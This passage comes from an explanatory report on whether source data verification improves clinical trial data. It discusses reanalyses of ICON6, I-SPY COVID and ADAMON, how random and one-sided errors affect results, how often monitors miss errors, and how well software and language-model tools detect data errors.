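| Hazard ratio for overall survival | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 95% confidence interval for overall survival | 0.99 to 1.42 | 0.99 to 1.41 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
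| p-value for overall survival | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.073 |
| Hazard ratio for survival without progression (95% confidence interval) | 1.29 (1.08 to 1.54) | 1.30 (1.09 to 1.54) | – |
| Patients whose tumours responded, control group | 26 of 266 | 33 of 266 | – |
| Patients whose tumours responded, experimental group | 56 of 267 | 51 of 267 | – |
| Odds ratio for tumour response | 2.45 (1.49 to 4.04) | 1.67 (1.04 to 2.68) | – |

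SDV found 29 more deaths, split almost equally between the control group (15) and the experimental group (14). The original survival analysis also limited the damage from missing these deaths, because it counted the patients as alive only until their last recorded follow-up. This lost some information but did not treat them as long-term survivors. Another 13 patients had a different date of death after SDV, and these errors showed no pattern either.

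Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. SDV changed the recorded time for 132 patients, a quarter of the trial, by up to 13 months. Yet the hazard ratio moved only from 1.29 to 1.30, because the changes went in both directions and affected both groups similarly.

For tumour response, by contrast, the difference in response rates fell from 11.2 percentage points to 6.7, though both databases showed a benefit from the experimental treatment. Part of the reason is that response involves judgement. Doctors measure tumours on a scan and compare them with earlier scans. If the sum of the tumours' diameters has shrunk by at least 30%, the patient has a partial response, so a small difference in measurement can move a patient from one category to another. Of the 460 scans classified in both databases, 62 were classified differently.

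Tudur Smith and colleagues checked whether these disagreements favoured one treatment and found little sign of it. Among patients with a classification in both databases, SDV changed the recorded response to a better one for 7.5% of the control group and 7.6% of the experimental group, and to a worse one for 6.7% and 8.9%, respectively. This comparison excludes patients who were missing from one database. Based on the published counts, SDV supplied a first classification for 29 control patients but only 14 experimental patients.

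The analysis counted patients without a scan as non-responders. The original database had no scan for 47% of the control group and 37% of the experimental group, which probably made the control treatment look worse than it was. After source data verification, the figures were 39% and 36%. The analysis also used each patient's best result across all scans, so finding another scan could improve a patient's recorded response but never worsen it. With only 82 responders in the original data, a few changes were enough to move the odds ratio.

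This doesn't prove that 1.67 is correct. SDV missed 35 scans that were in the original database, and some of the 125 it added probably came from routine care outside the trial's schedule. The original scans had been reviewed by a doctor who didn't know which treatment each patient had received, whereas the monitors may have lacked the expertise to interpret scans. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that tracking missing scans during the trial and having an independent committee read them would have worked better than SDV.

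Using the death register for survival data cost about £2,023, whereas verifying the data on site would have cost an estimated £21,412, assuming two hours per patient. Neither figure includes the time of site staff. The register and the verified data gave different death information for 53 patients, but the hazard ratio was again 1.18. The saving applies only to deaths, because no national register records whether a tumour has shrunk.

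### Random and one-sided errors

Whether errors bias a trial's result depends more on how they are distributed between the treatment groups than on how many there are. Here, an error is random if it is equally likely in either group, and one-sided if it makes one treatment look better or worse than it is.

Suppose 20% of patients on standard treatment have a heart attack, compared with 15% on a new drug, so the true difference is 5 percentage points. If a proportion *e* of outcomes is wrong in both directions, so that some heart attacks go unrecorded and some healthy patients have one recorded, a true rate *p* appears as:

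p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 1% of outcomes are wrong, the 20% becomes 20.6% and the 15% becomes 15.7%, so the difference shrinks to 4.9 points. In general, errors of this kind multiply the difference by 1 − 2*e*. The next table applies several kinds of error to a trial with 1,000 patients in each group.

| Error | Wrong outcomes | Standard treatment | New drug | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
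| None | 0 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
| 1% wrong at random | 20 | 20.6% | 15.7% | 4.9 points |
| 5% wrong at random | 100 | 23.0% | 18.5% | 4.5 points |
| A tenth of heart attacks missed in both groups | 35 | 18.0% | 13.5% | 4.5 points |
| A tenth missed with the new drug only | 15 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 6.5 points |
| A tenth missed with standard treatment only | 20 | 18.0% | 15.0% | 3.0 points |

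Fifteen missed heart attacks in the new drug's group change the result by 1.5 percentage points, while 20 random errors change it by 0.1. Because those 15 errors are only 0.75% of the trial's 2,000 outcomes, a sponsor that looked only at the overall error rate would probably be reassured. The sponsor has to count errors by treatment group and direction to learn whether they matter.

Buyse, Squifflet and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of data errors on the outcome of randomized clinical trials*, tested this by adding errors to data from two real trials, one of 1,186 patients with an eye disease and one of 736 with bowel cancer. Random errors in up to half the patients made the estimated treatment effects only slightly less precise. One-sided errors in even very few patients biased the estimates. The tolerance for random errors depends on the type of error. If every error turned a yes into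 a no or the reverse, errors in half the patients would completely erase the difference between treatments, as the formula shows.

Even a modest number of random errors makes a real benefit harder to detect. In the heart-attack example, a trial would need about 7% more patients to have the same chance of detecting the drug's effect if 1% of outcomes were wrong, and about 41% more if 5% were wrong. According to *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a review of published error rates, these rates are often high enough to require samples at least 20% larger. For data that staff extracted from medical records, the highest quarter of error rates ranged from 9% to 28% of fields, far more than SDV corrected in any of the trials described here.

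In *Ensuring trial validity by data quality assurance and diversification of monitoring methods* (2008), Baigent, Harrell and colleagues suggest using money saved by reducing site visits to fund larger or additional trials. More patients can make up for random errors but not for one-sided ones, and a larger trial would make the biased result look more certain. Random errors are a bigger problem in a trial meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, because they tend to make the two treatments look alike.

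One-sided errors are most likely when staff know which treatment a patient is receiving and the outcome depends on their judgement. According to Baigent and colleagues, if staff don't know the treatment, even invented data usually dilute the result without favouring either treatment. That fits the European stroke trial, where excluding the fraudulent site made no material difference. SDV is poor at detecting biased judgement, because the form will match whatever judgement is in the notes. It can still catch one-sided errors that arise between the notes and the form, as it may have done with the missing scans.

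### Two trials verified afterwards

ICON6 tested the drug cediranib in relapsed ovarian cancer. A British academic unit ran the trial with central checks and limited site visits, and the results were good enough for the manufacturer, AstraZeneca, to consider applying for approval. The team expected regulators to want more verification, so in 2014 contractors spent 594 visit days at 63 sites checking the data critical to the main outcomes against patients' notes (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*).

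The main analysis compared 118 patients on placebo with 164 who took cediranib throughout. Before verification, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.74), where a ratio below 1 favours the drug. After verification, it was still 0.57 (0.44 to 0.73). These results also include corrections from a separate comparison of the paper forms with the database, which found errors in 0.47% of key items and 0.18% of a sample of others. Those percentages measure typing errors at the trial office, although people sometimes read them as the yield of SDV. The contractors did not give the unit a summary of how many entries SDV had changed.

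Verification did change one part of the analysis. The statistical plan was to emphasise the hazard ratio unless there was evidence that the drug's relative benefit changed over time, in which case another measure would take precedence. After verification, the p-value for the test of change over time rose from 0.024 to 0.062, so the team switched to the hazard ratio. The benefit was large on either measure, but equally small corrections might have changed the conclusion of a trial whose main result was close to the threshold for significance.

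The corrections to side-effect data were larger. Verification raised the worst recorded grade of high blood pressure for about 12% of patients during chemotherapy and 12% during the later phase of treatment. The grading scale had changed after the trial began. Under the new version, a single reading of 140 over 90 could count as grade 2, but many doctors were still grading by whether the patient needed a change in treatment. The corrections did not favour either group, and the researchers doubt that they would have altered the overall view of the drug's safety. But they did change the estimate of how often the drug raised blood pressure.

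In I-SPY COVID, an American trial of 11 drugs for severe COVID-19, the sponsor did no SDV during enrollment. A federal funder later asked for it, which let the team measure what it would have added. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* that monitors verified data from 333 of the 1,111 patients between June and December 2022. Of the 340,532 fields checked, 1,234 (0.36%) changed. That figure includes some changes made for reasons other than SDV during those seven months.

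SDV changed the recorded day of recovery by one to seven days for nine patients, but it did not change any record of whether a patient had recovered or died. It also led to 11 new adverse event forms. Nine described events the sponsor already knew about, mostly from the daily checklist or laboratory data. The other two described events the sponsor had not known about, a mild heart attack and a serious gastrointestinal bleed. Both patients had been taking cyclosporine, but the investigators judged the events unrelated to the drug. SDV did not change the conclusions about any of the 11 drugs.

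Seven of the nine corrections to recovery dates made a drug look worse compared with the control treatment. All three in the drug groups made recovery later, and four of the six in the control group made it earlier. This is weak evidence of bias, because chance alone would produce at least seven in that direction about 9% of the time, but staff and patients did know who was receiving which drug. Corrections that made the drugs look worse were unlikely to change the conclusions, because ten of the drugs had already failed to show the large benefit the trial was looking for. The remaining drug had stopped early because it would have needed too much safety monitoring.

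The low error rate partly reflects careful data collection. Sites completed a short daily checklist of expected complications, and from April 2021 an experienced coordinator helped each new site enter data for its first five patients. By the end of the trial, 15 sites used software that copied laboratory results and medicines directly from the hospital's electronic records. At sites that adopted it, the error rate fell from 0.37% to 0.29%. A group of intensive-care doctors also met for about two hours a week to review deaths and other serious events. The result may not hold for a trial that drops SDV without these measures.

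The selection of patients is a more serious weakness. Sites largely chose whose data to verify, with no formal guidance, and may have preferred patients whose records were complete and easy to find. If so, the other 778 patients had more errors. Even if their records were just as good, the two new adverse events among 333 patients suggest that about five more remained undiscovered. Some of the people who evaluated the data collection had designed and run the trial, so they had some stake in showing that the data collection worked.

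### From few corrections to little value

SDV did not change the main conclusion of any of the three reanalysed trials, but three trials are too few to show that such changes are rare. Even if they were a random sample of all trials, this result would be compatible with SDV changing the conclusion in up to 63% of trials (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The true figure is almost certainly far lower, because random copying errors have little effect on most results. This reasoning is stronger evidence than the three trials, but it is weakest where errors may be biased in one direction or where a few events could change the result.

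Cost per correction is a poor measure of value. The I-SPY COVID team estimated that monitoring took 61,073 hours, or 183 per verified patient, including travel, meetings, reports and answering queries. It cost 6.1 million dollars, or about 4,862 dollars per error (though the per-error figure implies a total closer to 6.0 million). If the sites had made more mistakes, the cost per error would have been lower even though the trial would have been worse. The average also gives a corrected laboratory date the same weight as a newly discovered bleed. A sponsor deciding whether to pay for SDV needs to know what its corrections might prevent.

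The problem with averages is clearest for rare harms. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one patient in 200, and only one of the 300 patients who take it in a trial is affected. If the site fails to report that case, the trial has no record of the danger, yet the missing report is only one event among 600,000 entries. *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles* describes a similar case from a European registry of surgery for congenital heart defects. Maruszewski and colleagues (2005) found no statistical difference overall between the registry's verified and unverified data, but the unverified data lacked seven deaths.

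This is a good reason to check every patient's notes for unreported harms, but a much weaker reason to verify every temperature and date, because a monitor can look for a bleed or a death without doing that. In I-SPY COVID, someone read the hospital record, which prompted the query that revealed the heart attack.

For subjective outcomes, a low correction rate mainly shows that sites copied their judgements accurately. In ICON6, SDV left the hazard ratio at 0.57, but it rose to 0.64 when radiologists who did not know the patients' treatments reread the scans. The difference in median time to progression between the groups fell from about 2.3 months to 1.7. The drug still had a clear benefit. The radiologists' analysis covered slightly fewer patients and used only scans, whereas the original doctors could also count a general decline in health. Even so, repeating the judgement changed the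 estimate much more than SDV had. A sponsor worried about an outcome like this would probably do better to pay for independent readers than for more SDV.

The deterrent effect of SDV is harder to measure. People may copy more carefully when they expect someone to check, so a low correction rate could be a result of SDV rather than a reason to stop it. The 1,168 trials cannot settle this because all of them used SDV for at least 30% of their data. I-SPY COVID offers some evidence against a large effect, since its sites made few errors without SDV during enrolment. The cancer trial's team also decided on SDV only after recruitment had closed. Its data were less tidy, with a different date of diagnosis for 10% of patients, but its survival result held.

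Those sites still expected queries about their data, and many of their staff had probably learned their habits in trials with SDV, so their work doesn't show what would happen if most sponsors abandoned SDV for good. Deterrence may also affect fraud differently from carelessness. The cancer trial did not pay sites for each patient, so they had little reason to invent patients. Tudur Smith and colleagues warn that its results may not apply to commercial trials that pay per patient.

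Verification after a trial has ended also cannot show which errors earlier monitoring visits would have prevented. In ICON6, a monitor who noticed in the first weeks of the new grading scale that doctors were still using the old one could have warned every site. The records would have shown only a handful of corrections, although the warning might have prevented dozens of errors. Checking the notes of a few patients at several sites would probably have revealed the misunderstanding, so full SDV would not have been necessary. Randomised comparisons of monitoring can capture both deterrence and early correction, because they compare the errors that remain at the end of a trial under different amounts of checking.

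## How many errors the checkers miss

When monitors correct 1% of a trial's entries, they may have found nearly all the errors or only half of them. The number of corrections doesn't show which, and neither does comparing the trial's results before and after SDV, because any errors the monitors missed are in both datasets. Researchers have to evaluate SDV as they would a diagnostic test, by measuring how many errors it misses and how many correct entries it wrongly flags.

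### Measuring a monitor's accuracy

Suppose a monitor in the imaginary blood-pressure trial checks 10,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong. She finds 80 of the errors and also queries 50 correct entries. Her sensitivity, the share of errors she finds, is 80%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of correct entries she queries, is 50 out of 9,900, or about 0.5%. Because correct entries are so common, even this low rate makes 50 of her 130 queries unnecessary. Once the site has corrected the 80 errors, 20 remain. If the coordinator also responds to the false alarms by changing four correct entries, 24 errors remain.

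In a real trial, nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with. SDV changed 0.36% of the fields that monitors checked in I-SPY COVID. If the monitors found 90% of the errors, the original error rate was about 0.4%, but if they found half, it was 0.72%. Abbasi and colleagues did not have the same fields checked a second time, so their data fit either rate.

A second check is informative only if it is independent of the first. A monitor who sees a value of 148 on the form will look for 148 in the patient's notes, and may stop reading when she finds it. *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, by Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013), describes a check that avoided this problem in a British trial of three treatments for prostate cancer. Two experienced data managers filled in new forms from the notes of 161 patients without seeing the original forms.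 This took them an average of 51 minutes per patient.

When two forms differ, someone still has to decide which is right. Hamidi and colleagues call a difference between two values a discrepancy, because either or both could be wrong, and use "error" only for a value that differs from the truth. Researchers can avoid this decision by planting known errors in a copy of the data and counting how many a checker finds, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

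Two imperfect checks can also give a rough estimate of what both missed. In the British cancer trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues studied, 460 CT scans were in both the original database and the verified one, 125 were only in the verified one and 35 only in the original. SDV found 460 of the 495 scans in the original database, or 93%. If being missing from one database made a scan no more likely to be missing from the other, about 10 more scans (125 × 35 ÷ 460) were in neither. The true number is probably higher, since a scan filed in the wrong place is hard for anyone to find. Finding a scan is also easier than noticing that a doctor has misread it.

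The verified database in that trial also contained errors. It listed one patient as alive but gave a date of death, and it dated another patient's cancer progression to before the patient joined the trial. A simple consistency check could have flagged both.

### A review that found no accuracy figures

Hamidi and colleagues looked for published estimates of SDV's accuracy. They found 755 records by searching research databases up to October 2022 and following up citations. After screening, they read 182 articles in full and included 28, of which 16 reported quantitative results. None of the 16 gave SDV's sensitivity or its specificity (the share of correct entries that a check leaves alone), so they could not report a range for its accuracy.

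Most of the 16 studies compared one kind of monitoring with another, or counted how many of the monitors' findings led to a change in the database. One study recorded both what monitors found and missed, but only for informed consent. The studies also used different units, such as errors per data value, findings per patient or the proportion of sites with at least one finding, so Hamidi and colleagues could not combine the results.

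Some of these studies were small, according to the review's *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*. Mealer and colleagues (2013) compared remote SDV with on-site SDV using 5,954 values from 32 patients. Fougerou-Leurent and colleagues (2019) compared targeted SDV with 100% SDV, their gold standard, using 137,008 values from 126 patients in six trials. They concluded that the errors targeted SDV missed would not have affected the trials' outcomes, but acknowledged that fully verified data still contain errors. The comparison therefore could not detect errors that both methods missed.

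*Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* (Kondo et al., 2021) examined a diabetes trial with 67 patients at 11 sites. After the trial, monitors returned to the sites where they had checked only part of the data, verified the rest, and corrected nothing in the high-risk category. This is reassuring about the partial checks, but it may not hold at riskier sites, because the sponsor had assigned sites to partial or full SDV according to their risk. The final check could also have missed errors.

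The lack of accuracy figures makes partial SDV hard to plan, because the benefit of checking more depends on how good the checks are. Suppose 1% of a trial's entries are wrong. If monitors find 95% of the errors in what they check, verifying everything leaves an error rate of 0.05%, while verifying a random fifth leaves 0.81%. If they find only half, the figures are 0.5% and 0.9%, a much smaller difference. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that this may be why studies have found little difference between full and reduced SDV. They also point out that sponsors must keep calibration records for the devices used in a trial but have no comparable duty to measure how accurate their monitors are.

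### What remained after complete SDV

The largest recheck, by Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015) in *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, covered three phase III trials in osteoarthritis and osteoporosis, with 2,566 patients in total. During the trials, monitors verified all the data for the first ten patients at each site and for a quarter of patients overall. For the others, they verified consent, eligibility, drug accountability, the first adverse event and all serious adverse events. After the sponsor locked the databases, trained staff compared more than three million entries with the source records.

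Andersen and colleagues found errors in 0.27% of entries for fully verified patients and 0.53% for partly verified ones. The overall rate was 0.45%, and every site had errors. At these rates, a trial with 600,000 entries would have about 1,620 errors left after complete source data verification (SDV) and about 3,180 after partial SDV. They calculated that monitors would have to verify about 370 data points to prevent one error, and judged the improvement too small to justify complete SDV.

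These rates also allow a rough estimate of SDV's sensitivity. If the partly verified patients show what the data would have been like with little SDV, complete SDV removed about half of the errors (0.26 of 0.53 percentage points). The true share may be higher, because monitors had already checked some items for the partly verified patients and could have improved later entries by teaching the site's staff while checking the first ten patients. It may be lower if the final checkers tended to miss the same difficult errors as the monitors. The estimate covers only the errors that automatic queries and other data cleaning had missed, and these were probably harder to find than average.

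Andersen and colleagues found only minor differences between the two groups in variables of major importance to efficacy or safety. Monitors had verified several critical items for every patient, including all serious adverse events. The result therefore suggests that extending SDV to the remaining data added little protection for the data that mattered most, but it doesn't show that SDV of critical data is unnecessary.

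A follow-up, *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023), compared a trial that used risk-based monitoring with three that used "classic" monitoring. In the risk-based trial, monitors verified all the high-risk data and less of the rest. The classic trials followed the mixed rule described above, so the study doesn't compare risk-based monitoring with full SDV. The table shows the errors that checkers still found when they compared the final data with the source records.

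| Data | Risk-based monitoring | Classic monitoring | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.40% | 0.37% | Below 0.01 |
| Major efficacy data | 0.15% | 0.28% | Below 0.0001 |
| Major safety data | 0.49% | 0.67% | 0.15 |

Risk-based monitoring left a slightly higher error rate overall than classic monitoring but about half the rate in the major efficacy data, as its supporters would predict. The difference in safety data could easily be due to chance. Only one trial used risk-based monitoring, so better training or a simpler form could also explain the efficacy result, and error rates varied among the classic trials too. Under both approaches, the major safety data had a higher error rate than the data as a whole, even though monitors had given them special attention.

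### Why monitors miss errors

Monitors may miss errors because they are tired or have too much data to check. Hamidi and colleagues argue that SDV demands much the same mental work as extracting data from medical records, so its error rate is probably similarly high. They also cite decades-old research on manual inspection, which showed that inspectors' mistakes noticeably affect the quality of what they pass. But none of the trials described here tested whether monitors miss more errors late in the day or when they have more entries to check.

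There is better evidence that ambiguous records cause trouble. Lane and colleagues reported that interpreting the prostate patients' notes required specialist knowledge. *Validating a transnational fracture treatment registry using a standardized method* compared registry entries for 73 patients with their hospital records. The two disagreed on the admission date for 2.7% of patients, on whether a complication had occurred for 20.5%, and on how the surgeon had realigned the bone for 26%. These figures measure recording errors. A monitor would probably find the same items difficult to check, but the study did not test that.

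Easy mismatches may also draw a monitor's attention away from harder problems. She can spot a wrong digit by comparing the form with the notes, but an unreported fainting episode may be on page 40 of those notes. Abbasi and colleagues argue that verifying data of little value can distract monitors from critical data. The lower error rate in the major efficacy data under risk-based monitoring is consistent with this, but a proper test would have the same monitors check the same critical items with and without hundreds of trivial ones.

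### What software can check

Some I-SPY COVID sites used software in the simplest way, to transfer data directly from the hospital's records instead of copying them by hand. *Comparing the Accuracy of Traditional vs. Electronic Health Record Extracted Data* (2025) found that data collected this way in a trial were significantly more accurate than data collected traditionally. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that a computer could then confirm that the form matches the record, or that SDV of the transferred items might become unnecessary.

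Software can also compare entries with a separate source. In *Validation of a nationwide clinical quality registry*, van de Sanden, Nielen and colleagues (2026) did this for a Dutch registry of stomach and oesophageal cancer surgery. The software used fixed rules to compare 6,390 entries for 639 patients with the hospitals' insurance claims, and flagged 513 entries (8%). Hospital staff checked 75 of the flags against the medical records and confirmed only 31 as errors, so 59% were false alarms. The worst item was readmission to intensive care. The software flagged it for 41% of patients, but staff confirmed two of the 11 flags they checked.

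The researchers wanted to check 40 items but could check only 10, mostly because claims data did not include the others, such as complications after surgery. They did not measure how many errors the software missed. A doctor checked 4,860 entries by hand and found discrepancies in 1.5%, but those entries came from a different sample of patients, so comparing the two results cannot show what each method missed.

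Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read free text that fixed rules cannot. Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, evaluated a product from their own company, Octozi. They created artificial patients by recombining entries from a real cancer trial, then planted errors in 10% of the data points, such as severity scores that did not fit the description of the event. The software found 97.5% of the errors, and 77.2% of its flags were correct.

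That precision would be much lower with realistic data. Assuming a tenth of the data points in the evaluation were wrong, the software flagged about 3.2% of the correct ones. At the same rates, in 100,000 entries with the 0.45% error rate from the osteoporosis and osteoarthritis trials, it would find 439 of 450 errors but also flag about 3,200 correct entries, so about seven out of eight flags would be wrong. The software also compares forms only with one another, not with the patient's notes, so it would miss a fainting episode that nobody recorded on a form.

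Purri and colleagues also asked ten experienced reviewers to work for 30 minutes with spreadsheets and then 30 minutes with the software. The reviewers' error rate fell from 54.67% to 8.48%, and the average number of data points they cleaned correctly rose from 3.4 to 20.5. It is believable that the software helped, but the study probably exaggerates the benefit because everyone used the software second, after more practice with the task and a longer tutorial.

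Another test planted errors in simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients. Oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% and GPT o4-mini-high found 87.8%, according to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026). Few studies measure how many errors experts miss, but finding errors within a summary is a different task from comparing a form with its source.

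Several studies had models extract data from medical notes, which is the first half of SDV. Their results depend heavily on the reference standard:

- In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a study of breast cancer records, validation found discrepancies in 83 of 900 data points from a model and none of 900 from manual review.
- In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's answers matched 83.8% of the routine data in the test set. When people reviewed those routine data, about 7.5% turned out to be wrong, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been correct.
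- In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, senior oncologists reviewed 128 disagreements between a model and the human reference without knowing which answer was which. They upheld the reference in 98 cases. The corrections were enough for the model to meet the study's standard for classifying how tumours had responded to treatment.

The oncologists reviewed only the disagreements, which favours the model. Correcting the reference can raise the model's score but never lower it, and errors that the model and the human both made go undetected.

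There is therefore little evidence on how well language models perform SDV itself. None of these studies tested this directly by giving a model the completed forms and patients' notes from a real trial, then comparing its flags with an independent reading of both. The models named in them all date from 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but sponsors would still need to know the false-alarm rate at the low error rates found in real trials.

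### A good check of some data or a weaker check of all

Suppose, for illustration, that one detector finds 70% of errors and another finds 95%, but a sponsor can afford to use the better one only on critical data. The trial has 600,000 entries, of which 24,000 are critical, and 1% of both critical and noncritical entries are wrong. Each detector also queries 0.5% of correct entries.

| | 70% detector on all data | 95% detector on critical data only |
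|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 600,000 | 24,000 |
| Errors found | 4,200 | 228 |
| Critical errors left | 72 | 12 |
| Other errors left | 1,728 | 5,760 |
| Correct entries queried | 2,970 | 119 |

Checking everything leaves less than a third as many errors in total as the targeted check, but six times as many critical ones. The targeted check leaves 60 fewer critical errors and 4,032 more of the others, so even at the same cost it is the better choice if a critical error is more than about 67 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That ratio is plausible when comparing an unreported death with a mistyped temperature, but less so if the other data include laboratory results that might reveal a side effect.

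A single human monitor may not achieve the 95% rate, given how many errors complete SDV left in the osteoporosis and osteoarthritis trials, but a sponsor could have several people check the critical data separately. If each independently finds 70% of the errors, two would together find 91% and three would find 97.3%. Three rounds would require 72,000 checks, only 12% of the number needed to check every entry once. The gain would be smaller if the checkers tended to miss the same errors, such as a diagnosis that only a specialist would question.

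The targeted check also depends on the sponsor's list of critical items. If the list covers all the errors that matter, the better detector finds 95% of them. If it covers 80%, the better detector finds 76%, still slightly more than the weaker detector finds by checking everything. If it covers less than about 74%, the weaker detector finds more.

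## Partial and full monitoring compared

Calculations like these depend on assumed detection rates and on the sponsor's guess about which items matter. Researchers can avoid those assumptions by randomly assigning sites to full or partial monitoring, then having independent auditors count the remaining faults. Few teams have attempted this because it requires many sites, two sets of monitors and a long round of audits.

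### ADAMON

ADAMON tested the German risk classes of 2009 by comparing extensive monitoring with risk-adapted monitoring. Brosteanu and colleagues ran it at 213 sites in 11 academic trials, including trials of surgery for broken wrists, chemotherapy for brain tumours and breathing treatment for very premature babies. They assigned 104 sites to extensive monitoring, in which monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, and carried out full SDV. The other 109 sites had risk-adapted monitoring, with fewer visits and partial SDV. None of the trials was in the highest risk class, because the two approaches hardly differ there.

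ADAMON randomised whole sites because a monitor who finds a misunderstanding will explain the rule to the staff, which affects all their patients. Each approach had its own monitors. Nobody told the sites which kind of monitoring they had, although staff may have guessed from the number of visits. Every site knew it would be audited, so staff at lightly monitored sites also had a reason to be careful, and the trial may therefore understate any deterrent effect of full SDV.

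Auditors visited 156 sites, mostly after recruitment had ended, and examined the files of 1,618 patients. They usually worked in pairs, had no earlier involvement in the trial and did not know how monitors had checked the site. The audits took 523 days, or about 2.6 hours per patient. Using a manual written for each trial, the auditors looked for major faults in five areas and counted only those that still existed. They did not count a missing endpoint if the site had entered it after a monitor noticed, but they did count a blood test skipped before treatment, whether or not a monitor had noticed, because it could not be done afterwards.

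The table shows the share of audited patients with at least one major fault.

| Area | Extensive monitoring | Risk-adapted monitoring | Common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 64.2% (485 of 755) | 59.2% (511 of 863) | – |
| Consent | 16.2% | 13.8% | Date beside the signature missing, late or not written by the patient |
| Eligibility | 22.0% | 19.1% | Required measurement missing, late or out of range |
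| Treatment | 27.8% | 22.6% | Rule for changing the treatment ignored |
| Endpoints | 29.7% | 22.7% | Endpoint measured badly or not at all |
| Serious adverse events | 18.4% | 18.1% | Event reported late or never |

Risk-adapted monitoring has the lower figure in every row, but the two groups contained different mixes of trials. One trial, in which only about 30% of patients had a major fault, supplied a quarter of the patients under risk-adapted monitoring and a seventh of those under extensive monitoring. The share of patients with a major fault was lower under extensive monitoring in five trials and higher in six. This share varied far more between trials, from 18% to 99%, than between the two approaches.

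After adjusting for trial and site, the estimated effect of risk-adapted monitoring was −0.04 on the logit scale (95% confidence interval −0.40 to 0.33). A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so −0.04 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.96, or practically no difference.

Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site as risk-adapted monitoring. The ratio was 5.2 in the low-risk trials, where the risk-adapted scheme normally allowed a single visit.

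### What the margin allowed

Finding no significant difference proves little by itself, because a study with 20 patients would probably find none either. ADAMON therefore tested for non-inferiority. Before the study, the team set a margin, the largest increase in faults it would accept. Risk-adapted monitoring would count as non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval lay below that margin. The margin was 0.60 on the logit scale (an odds ratio of 1.82), and the upper end of the interval was 0.33, so risk-adapted monitoring met the criterion.

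The same margin represents a different number of patients depending on how common faults are:

| Patients with a major fault under extensive monitoring | Highest rate the margin would have tolerated | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12% | 9% |
| 20% | 31% | 26% |
| 50% | 65% | 58% |
| 64% | 77% | 71% |

The first row shows the planning scenario, in which the team accepted a rise of five percentage points. Because faults turned out to be so common, the margin would have allowed a rise of about 12 points. Many sponsors would refuse a monitoring plan that left 12 more patients in every hundred with a major fault. However, risk-adapted monitoring would also have passed with a stricter margin of 0.34. The largest increase compatible with the result is 8.2 points, which applies when about half of patients have a fault.

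Brosteanu and colleagues designed the scheme they tested, so they had an interest in its success. The blinded auditors and the margin set in advance are good protection against bias from that interest.

### What risk-adapted monitoring missed

Monitors reported at least one finding for 61.6% of patients under extensive monitoring and 33.3% under risk-adapted monitoring. The gap arose because they checked fewer patients under risk-adapted monitoring. Among patients whose records they checked in all five areas, the figures were 62.0% and 64.1%. The sponsor therefore got about the same picture of how well a trial was going from a sample, but remained unaware of faults affecting patients outside it.

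Extensive monitoring found nearly twice as many patients with problems as partial monitoring did, yet auditors later found about the same number of faults in both groups. One reason is that sites couldn't repair most of what the monitors found. In 227 cases staff had ignored a rule for changing treatment, and in another 166 they had taken the measurement the rule depended on late or not at all. In some trials the response to monitors' reports was also too weak to deal with systematic problems.

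Consent was the one area where the researchers could compare monitors' and auditors' findings patient by patient. Both had checked it for 1,402 patients, and they agreed on 73.3% of them, with similar rates under extensive (73.6%) and risk-adapted (73.0%) monitoring. The agreement rate understates how well the monitors did, because in 298 patients they had reported a fault that the auditors did not, which the researchers attribute to sites having corrected it. The auditors found faults in only 76 patients for whom monitors had reported none. If every fault the monitors reported was real and the auditors overlooked nothing, the monitors had detected faults in 432 of 508 affected patients, or 85%. They probably detected a smaller share of faults elsewhere, since consent forms are easier to check than most medical records.

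The most worrying difference is in the reporting of serious adverse events (SAEs). The auditors found 290 SAEs that sites had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, 23 of 128 (18%) had never been reported, compared with 50 of 162 (31%) under risk-adapted monitoring. These totals leave out SAEs that sites reported on time, so the percentages are not shares of all SAEs. Per 1,000 audited patients, there were about 30 unreported events under extensive monitoring and 58 under risk-adapted monitoring. Neither comparison adjusts for the different mix of trials or for the possibility that a few careless sites accounted for many of the unreported events.

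ADAMON's main result could not show this difference because late and missing reports both counted as major faults. If a monitor found an unreported event and the site then reported it late, the patient still counted as having a fault. The two groups therefore look the same on SAEs in the first table. Whether a report is late or missing matters a great deal for the safety of a new drug, since a late report of liver failure at least reaches the sponsor.

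If monitoring taught staff to avoid mistakes, audits should have found fewer faults for patients who joined a site later. Brosteanu and colleagues saw no consistent trend like this under either approach and concluded that there was no evidence of prevention. They did not publish the underlying figures, and with an average of ten audited patients per site, a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Every site also had some monitoring, so ADAMON cannot show what would have happened with none.

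### OPTIMON and a different verdict

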